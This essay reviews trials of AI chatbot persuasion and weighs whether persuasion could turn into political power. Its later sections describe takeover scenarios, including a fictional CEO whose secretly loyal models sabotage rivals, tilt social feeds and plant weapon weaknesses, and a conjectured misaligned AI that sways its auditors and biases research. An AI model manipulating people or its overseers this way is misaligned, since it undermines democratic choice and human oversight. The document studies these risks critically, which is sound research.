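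The chatbot that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one that favoured Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. The larger shift is about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had less preferred.

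These effects are much smaller than the 9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found on policy issues. The scales and samples differ, but smaller effects make sense here because nearly every American already had an opinion of Trump by the autumn of 2024. Similarly, the visits by foreign leaders that Goldsmith and colleagues studied had their lasting effect on people with no opinion of the visitor. A Trump supporter whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump, so a shift of this size could change the votes only of people near the middle of the scale.

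The comparison with advertisements is indirect, because it sets Lin and colleagues' result beside those of older studies with different participants. Chen and colleagues compared AI conversations with a campaign video directly. On college fees for immigrants, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with the four models in that experiment raised it by an average of 20.3 points. Here the figures do represent shares of people, because Chen and colleagues counted anyone who expressed any support as being in favour. As in the Chinese video experiment, a small move across the middle of the scale therefore counts as a change of position.

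The campaign video on the minimum wage failed to play, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect from an earlier study of theirs, adjusting for differences between the two samples. They put it at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues. The models never refused to argue the side they were given.

In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, which take most people two or three minutes to read. The chatbots therefore held people's attention several times as long as the video did. The comparison is fair for a campaign choosing between an advertisement and a chat, provided that voters would agree to chat. It is weaker evidence of whether the chatbots' arguments were better.

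### Chatbots against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave the human persuaders a better chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people on Prolific had text conversations with a person or an AI model, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

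The human persuaders came from four groups. The weakest were 132 ordinary Prolific users. The researchers found 87 better persuaders by running a tournament among 1,154 other people and keeping roughly the top tenth. They also hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and recruited 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

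| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who agreed less with the position at the start. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

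Most of the debaters came back for a second round after two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by just 1 point, which could have been chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

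The same round included an AI that had to roughly match the debaters' reply length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while an ordinary AI reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

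The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write. Hackenburg and colleagues think the claims account for most of the effect, because the groups that made more claims, human or AI, moved opinion more. However, the constraint changed length and speed together, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered. Someone who receives 300 words at once may be impressed by the amount, or may have less time to think of objections.

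The platform also restricted the human persuaders in ways that a real campaign would not. Nobody could paste text into the chat, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for an answer. Hackenburg and colleagues had to block pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. A campaign worker who could paste prepared paragraphs would probably lose to the AI by a smaller margin.

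### Does it help to know who is listening?

Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns personalisation, or fitting a message to facts about its recipient. Early results seemed to justify the worry. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT had matched to readers' psychological profiles influenced them more than generic messages did.

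Later trials, on many more people, found much smaller gains from personalisation. In the 2025 trials on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They gave the model each participant's first rating and explanation of it, trained models on conversations labelled with nine further facts such as age, gender and party, and gave the same information to the predictor that picked the replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

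The best-known evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive has since weakened. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and party. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a human.

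Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was also more persuasive with personal facts than without them, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, and personalisation could have changed the odds of agreeing with GPT-4 by anything from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). A useful gain is still possible, but the trial was too small to establish one, with only 150 debates in each of the four combinations of opponent and information.

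The researchers also had GPT-4 write only one or two sentences at each stage of those debates. It did not beat humans when it lacked personal facts, which fits the later finding that an AI has no advantage over the best humans when its messages are limited to human length.

Personalisation can also do harm when it relies on wrong facts about the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Appeals written for the reader's kind of person raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, while appeals written for a different kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A foreign campaign that buys poor data on voters might therefore do better to ignore the data.

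Personal data such as age and party may add little in a conversation, because the person supplies the most useful information themselves. Someone who writes that they would support a carbon tax if it did not raise their parents' heating bills has told the chatbot which argument to make. No trial has tested this directly, but it would explain why tailoring helps in some studies of single messages and hardly at all in long chats.

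Changing a chatbot's manner has not made it much more persuasive either. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked for donations. The changes affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect how much they gave.

### Signing petitions and giving money

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to act, which takes more effort than changing an answer on an opinion scale. In the study, 14,779 British adults each talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, they had to open a separate website, enter their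 name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it by 19.7 points. The second experiment used new instructions designed to get people to act, so the larger effect is not evidence that newer models are more persuasive. People also gave the organisations about 8 pence more of their participation bonus.

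Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the model mix all the techniques. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act did nearly as well as the best strategy.

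Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, and concluded that trials measuring only opinion may mislead people about AI's ability to change behaviour. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The correlations compare versions of the treatment, 15 in the first experiment and 8 in the second, rather than individuals. With eight versions, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.8. All eight also raised signing by similar amounts, which leaves little variation for attitudes to explain.

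When the researchers split people by earlier opinion, they found that the chatbots changed attitudes mostly among those who did not already support the petition and raised signing mostly among those who did. Somebody who dislikes facial recognition may need only a reminder and a link to sign, while somebody who favours it may come to see the objections and still not sign. Political campaigners have long treated persuading opponents and mobilising supporters as separate jobs.

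In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had collected more than £800,000. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it after the conversation. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers typed to participants on a survey site, which is not how they usually work, and the trial did not test how they would have done on a doorstep.

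### Ten months later

Much of the effect fades. One month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 trials, participants retained 36% to 42% of the change. In September 2026, 2,782 people who had taken part in the tests of debaters and canvassers rated the same issues again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

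In the survey, a conversation of about 14 minutes had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, which is unusual and hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But about six-sevenths of the initial change had disappeared by the follow-up, which the researchers had not registered in advance, and the true remaining effect could be as small as 0.4 points. In the charity experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer made a detectable difference to what they gave.

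A person who uses the same chatbot every day might hear an argument many times, and nobody knows yet whether the effect would build or would wear off as the argument became familiar. All the trials described here measured the effect of one conversation, or of a few on different issues.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written messages on policy moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw an AI label believed it, yet their views moved about as much as those of people who thought a human had written the message. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people recognised GPT-4 about three times in four and were still persuaded by it.

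Information about the persuader's motives seems to work better than a bare label. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics, and was less persuasive when they thought it politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning before the conversation, and in one study also told people what the model was trying to achieve. Such warnings give people a reason to discount the argument, which a label does not. But they depend on somebody knowing the motive, and a covert campaign would try to hide it.

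A chatbot can change people's opinions even when it isn't designed to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people spoke aloud with an AI and then rated their opinion on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). An AI that argued for neither side still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", about as much as another version moved them by arguing the opposite case. Someone trying to build a neutral chatbot could therefore shift opinion without noticing.

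### Paid listeners and cheap actions

The participants in these trials had agreed to take part for money, whereas a voter at home can close the chat, and most people never start a political argument with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants could have left after two exchanges without losing pay, but stayed for seven on average. This suggests they found the conversations interesting, though they had already chosen to do a survey.

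The actions also required little effort or sacrifice. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the money that people gave away was a bonus they had just received. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can get people to make a larger sacrifice for a political cause, such as joining a strike or giving up a day to canvass. The participants in the best-controlled trials were British or American adults online, and the chatbot never spoke openly for a foreign government in these trials. Listeners might trust it less if it did.

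Almost all the participants heard only one side. In an election, they would also hear replies from the other campaign, newspapers and friends. In the Chinese video experiment, most of the gain for China's political system disappeared when people also saw an American video. Two chatbots arguing opposite cases to the same person might cancel each other out in a similar way, unless one side had a much better model or reached many more people. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study did have to argue back, and in most conditions they ended the debate more attached to the side they had been given.

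Trials also lag behind the technology. The newest models in the large trials are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and researchers do not yet seem to have published a trial of any model released since September 2026. The models' persuasiveness has not clearly improved as fast as their other abilities. The best version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points in early 2025, and the newer models that faced the debaters averaged about 13 or 14 points. But the later trials used different issues and always told the models to argue from facts, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the trend.

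## Whether AI persuasion could become political power

The chatbot trials measured opinions, signatures and small donations. Some writers on AI go further and expect that a more capable system, or whoever controls it, could gain power over a government by persuading people. Nye never claimed that much for soft power, which he thought was rarely enough on its own.

### From a conversation to a government

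The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which listed "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, notes for an online reading group on the book, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to act as it wanted. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and beating 56 debaters one at a time in a text chat falls far short of that.

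*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an undated essay from an online forum on AI, argues that an AI would need only slightly superhuman persuasion to gain political power. It could help one or more ambitious people try to take over a country, and put more effort into the ones who made progress. Lenin, Napoleon and Hitler took power without such help, so the essay treats this as possible. One objection is that they were lucky, since Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. The essay answers that an AI could also wait, and could back many people at once. Backing many people helps only if their plots don't all fail for the same reason, and it makes discovery more likely. The essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail, but does not estimate how many.

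The essay's first targets would be the heads of AI companies. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and hundreds of millions of people talk to their products, which also write much of the world's code.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a fictional story in which the head of the leading AI company has secretly made its models loyal to him. His AI writes his speeches and tells him what to post. It does the same for everyone else with ambitions, but a little less well, and it sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also runs most social media feeds, or writes the code for them, and promotes flattering stories about him. An ally wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The CEO then replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to him, until the president has no real authority.

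Members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the story, guess that there is a 2% to 20% chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator, provided that AI does not take over by itself. The story assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, that nobody else can check those goals, and that one company is far ahead of the rest.

Much of what happens in the story is not persuasion. Secretly tilting social media feeds is sharp power by Nye's standard of openness. The chief executive also shares technology and medicine with other countries, which makes them more willing to accept his rules for space. Kastner calls this a form of soft power, but Nye would count most of it as payment. The AI has also hidden weaknesses in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons that the chief executive could use if persuasion failed.

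### Rivals and their own machines

The essay on slightly-super persuasion grew out of an argument with a friend, who held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient market, a bargain disappears as soon as traders notice it. The friend thought that tricks for gaining power similarly stop working because people notice strange events and push back, whereas a computer can be secure one minute and hacked the next.

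Moldova, whose government warned voters for years about Russian payments, is evidence that countries can adapt to foreign influence. Romania is weaker evidence, because its authorities acted only after the first round of the presidential election. A country can adapt too late to stop the attempt that prompted it to act, and someone trying to take over a state may need to succeed only once.

In the forum discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one commenter guessed that slight sabotage and slightly biased feeds could make a takeover at most ten times as likely, for example by raising the odds from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. The commenter doubted that TikTok, which had a similar influence over what people watched, could ever have installed a much more pro-Chinese candidate in the United States, but thought the plan would probably work if the AI were "wildly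 superhuman" at politics.

Kastner replied that the AI might need only the skill of the best human politicians if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its approaches to them. He added that the chief executive had to start with power and prestige.

Whether AI persuasion could become political power depends a good deal on whether rivals have their own AI. If several companies offer models of similar quality, a politician who distrusts one can use another, so competition limits the influence of any one model. If one company is far ahead, its opponents have to take advice from its model or do without. Kastner's assumption of a commanding lead therefore matters at least as much as his assumptions about persuasion.

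Equal access would not remove the problem entirely. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models decide which positions a model will argue for, so they could favor one side even if both used the same product. The researchers also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

### A sum for the mass route

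An AI could work on a government through the voters, as Western radio and Chinese television tried to do. A rough estimate of the effect multiplies three numbers: the share of the public that has the conversation, how far it moves them, and how much of the change lasts until the decision. For illustration:

5% reached × 10 points × 40% remaining = 0.2 points

The 10 points are close to what the British trials found immediately, and the 40% is close to what they found after one month. The 5% is invented. The result is the average shift across the whole public on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement.

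A shift of 0.2 points is tiny, and other reasonable numbers make it smaller. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again ten months later, about a seventh of the initial effect remained, which would leave a total of 0.07 points. Using the larger shift towards a candidate in the 2024 American election trial, 3.9 points, gives 0.08 points after a month. Opponents would also have chatbots, and if they reached the same people with a model 4 points less persuasive, about the AI's lead over the coached debaters, the better model would gain only 0.08 points. An effect of this size could still matter in an election as close as Michigan's in 2016, although a one-point shift on a scale of agreement usually changes the vote by less than a point.

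The number of voters a chatbot can reach is the least certain part of estimating its political effect. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and criticise most AI research for studying only acceptance. In two experiments with 10,417 people, conversations with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. After adding the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But campaigns can buy more advertisements much more easily than they can get more voters to talk to a chatbot. Newer models have been more persuasive than a campaign video, so the cost advantage has probably grown. Campaigns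 have reportedly begun using AI to text with voters, but no published trial shows how many votes this wins.

People come to chatbots on their own, so a chatbot's maker does not have to seek an audience. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.30 million conversations between users and AI models from 2023 to 2025. About 3.9% touched on politics, and most of these were practical requests, such as explaining a policy or drafting a letter to an agency. The conversations came from public datasets, including ones drawn from a site for comparing models and from links that users chose to share, so the percentage does not represent all users.

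A company could instead tilt its chatbot's everyday answers. If 40% of adults asked it about politics and the tilt moved each of them by 1 point, public opinion would shift by 0.4 points, twice the first estimate. New answers could renew the effect as it faded. Both numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company with a popular product could have more influence than a campaign with a very persuasive one. Outsiders could also detect a tilt across millions of conversations more easily than one in a single private chat, because anyone can ask the model the same questions and publish the answers.

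People discount sources they distrust, but so far this has protected them little against AI persuasion. In the first of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that admitted to being an AI was about as persuasive as one that introduced itself as a human. The difference was 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. Participants in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues also could not tell who was misleading them. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

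Even a larger shift in opinion would amount to political power only if it changed a government's decision. American tariffs angered European voters in 2025, a far larger shift in opinion than any chatbot has produced, but their governments still made a deal with the United States.

### Three votes in Ankara

A persuader who can reach the people who make a decision does not need to persuade the public. In 2003, a motion to let American troops into Turkey fell three votes short in parliament, and it would have passed if any three of the 19 deputies who abstained had voted for it.

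Suppose that a persuader talks to all 19 deputies, that each has a 10% chance of giving way, and that their decisions are independent. The chance of winning none is 13.5%, exactly one 28.5%, and exactly two 28.5%, which leaves about a 29% chance of winning at least three. If each deputy has a 30% chance of giving way, the chance of winning at least three rises to about 95%. The last column of the table covers the case where the decisions are not independent and either all 19 give way or none do.

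| Chance that each deputy gives way | Chance of three or more, if independent | Chance of three or more, if all move together |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 29% | 10% |
| 30% | 95% | 30% |

These figures are illustrative, and both assumptions behind them are disputable. Deputies are not independent, because they listen to the same party leaders, read the same newspapers and, in this case, received the same kind of angry text messages from voters. A deputy may switch only if others do. Real deputies probably fall somewhere between the two columns, whose figures differ greatly in the bottom row.

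Nobody knows the chance of persuading each deputy either. In trials with American state legislators, lobbyists raised support by at most about 3 points, and they were asking for far less than a war. If the chance here were 3%, the persuader would almost certainly fail. But a deputy who abstains on a vote like this probably finds the arguments close to balanced, and should be easier to persuade than a legislator picked at random. At the other extreme, the AI won over nearly half of its opponents in the trials against debaters, but those opponents had no party or voters to answer to.

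The calculation also includes only one persuader. The motion's opponents could have tried to persuade the 264 deputies who voted for it. If each had a 1% chance of changing sides, the motion would lose about 2.6 votes on average, cancelling most of the first persuader's gain.

The Ankara vote is also an example chosen with hindsight. In Sofia nobody voted against taking part, so winning over the abstaining Socialists would not have changed the outcome. Someone who wants to swing a vote has to know in advance which votes will be close, or try to influence all of them.

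Still, the pivotal route avoids two of the main limits on persuading the public. A persuader needs the attention of 19 people instead of millions, and a change of mind has to last only until the vote.

### When officials ask the machine

Strangers struggle to get a private conversation with a deputy, and a chatbot sending unrequested messages would probably do no better than the lobbyists. But officials may start the conversation themselves. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. That year *New Scientist* obtained records showing that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small firms were slow to adopt AI. The British government also gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant in late 2024, and they reported saving 26 minutes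 a day, mostly on routine office work.

These examples show that officials use AI models, but not how often a model changes a decision. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymakers, describes four things that models can do for them: collect material, interpret it, combine it into an overall view, and write drafts. Drafting is perhaps what they currently do best. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six commercial models as advisers to legislators, comparing their reasoning about real Romanian bills with the official statements of the reasons for those bills. Tests like this can identify a model that reasons badly or leans to one side, but they do not measure whether a legislator would follow its advice.

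Each of the four tasks gives a model some influence without openly trying to persuade anyone. For example, a transport minister choosing a standard for railway signals might ask a chatbot for a one-page comparison. The page could give the accident figures for both standards but leave out the cost of retraining drivers for one of them. Every sentence would be true, and the minister would have no reason to resist, because he asked for the page and sees no lobbyist behind it.

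A chatbot, like the researchers who informed the mayors in Brazil and the legislators in New Mexico, appears to have no stake in the decision, even when its maker has one.

The influence of AI advice, like that of a lobbyist's, is also limited because a minister can check it. He can ask his civil servants what retraining costs, and a signal-maker in his constituency will tell him if they get it wrong. He can also put the same question to another company's model. These checks work against one slanted model but would miss an error or bias that all the models shared, and they get weaker if the civil servants use the same chatbot as the minister.

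The people who oversee AI may be among the most important officials it could persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a concern that an AI with the wrong goals could influence its human auditors. A commenter on Kastner's story suggested that a model doing a company's research could bias the experiments to steer the company towards a decision that served the model's goals. This is still conjecture, but such persuasion would rely on evidence, which careful people find hardest to dismiss.

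Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described how AI could change society without anyone intending it. He worries that AI systems could become so much a part of society that people rely on them without understanding them, and that "society can just veer off in a sort of strange direction" (The Washington Times, 2025). That would be a serious loss of control, but it would not be soft power, because nobody would be getting an outcome they had sought.

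### Months with the same chatbot

Participants in the trials had no prior relationship with the people or models trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. Many people now talk to the same chatbot every day, and they may come to see it more as a friend than as an advertisement.

Suppose someone discusses an issue with a chatbot once a month, each conversation moves them 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next one. After several months, they would be about 17 points from where they started just after each conversation, and about 7 points just before the next. Repetition would therefore roughly maintain a change that would otherwise disappear, but the change would eventually stop growing. The effect would be smaller if people tired of the argument, and larger if they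 came to trust the chatbot more. No trial has yet measured which happens.

The essay on slightly-super persuasion cites "AI psychosis" as evidence that the effect can be far larger. This is an informal name for cases where people develop delusions over long conversations with a chatbot, and some have wrecked their lives as a result. The essay concludes from this that smarter models will be able to do the same to more stable people. But reports of these cases don't show how many users had similar conversations without harm, and many of those affected may already have been ill.

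The cases also show people losing their judgement rather than carrying out somebody's plan. One commenter on Kastner's story objected that research shows AI can nudge large groups of people, but not that it can get particular individuals to take specific actions. The petition trials have since supplied a little of that missing evidence, though mostly for people who already agreed with the petition.

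### How far a stronger system could go

*Levels of superpersuasion*, another online essay, ranks possible AI systems by persuasiveness, from one less persuasive than a good salesman to one that can make people do anything. The levels in between are a system as persuasive as an ordinary human, one as persuasive as a charismatic leader, and one that matches such a leader while tailoring its message to each of millions of listeners. According to the essay, anything above that third level is probably impossible.

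Its main reason is that intelligence can't make up for having few ways to influence people. A chess program far better than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces, and an AI that can only write text is similarly limited. People also do what others want partly because they get something in return, such as money, status or company, which words alone do not provide. Leaders with exceptional charm usually had help from circumstances. Rasputin influenced the Russian imperial couple because they believed he could heal their son, and men he had not won over murdered him.

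The trials support part of this. The highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a human debater, so the volume and speed of its writing seem to have mattered more than greater skill. A stronger model can write even more, but people can read only so fast. Personalisation has also added very little, which fits the essay's tentative claim that about a hundred types of message would work nearly as well as one for each person.

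A commenter on the other essay argues that AI may improve more slowly at persuasion than at mathematics, because human minds evolved to persuade one another and may already be close to the limit, while evolution never rewarded proving theorems. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected more broadly to Bostrom that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a closer comparison.

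But one trial of one conversation cannot detect everything a stronger system might do. *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that an AI could gain authority by running a company or a government unusually well, which would give people a reason to obey that no chat could supply. Kastner replies to his critics that a single system could coordinate its persuasion. It could talk to a minister, his colleagues, his party's donors and his voters, knowing what each had said in confidence, and give each of them a different reason for the same decision. No lobbyist can do that, and it would change the Turkish calculation, because deputies' influence on one another would then help the persuader.

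Researchers could test a modest version of Kastner's scenario without waiting for a superintelligence. One group of local councils would be briefed by a single AI system that talked to every member and remembered all the conversations. Another group would get the same facts from separate systems that shared no information. If the first group's votes shifted more, the case for Kastner's scenario would be stronger. If they did not, his reply would be much weaker, at least for the systems tested.
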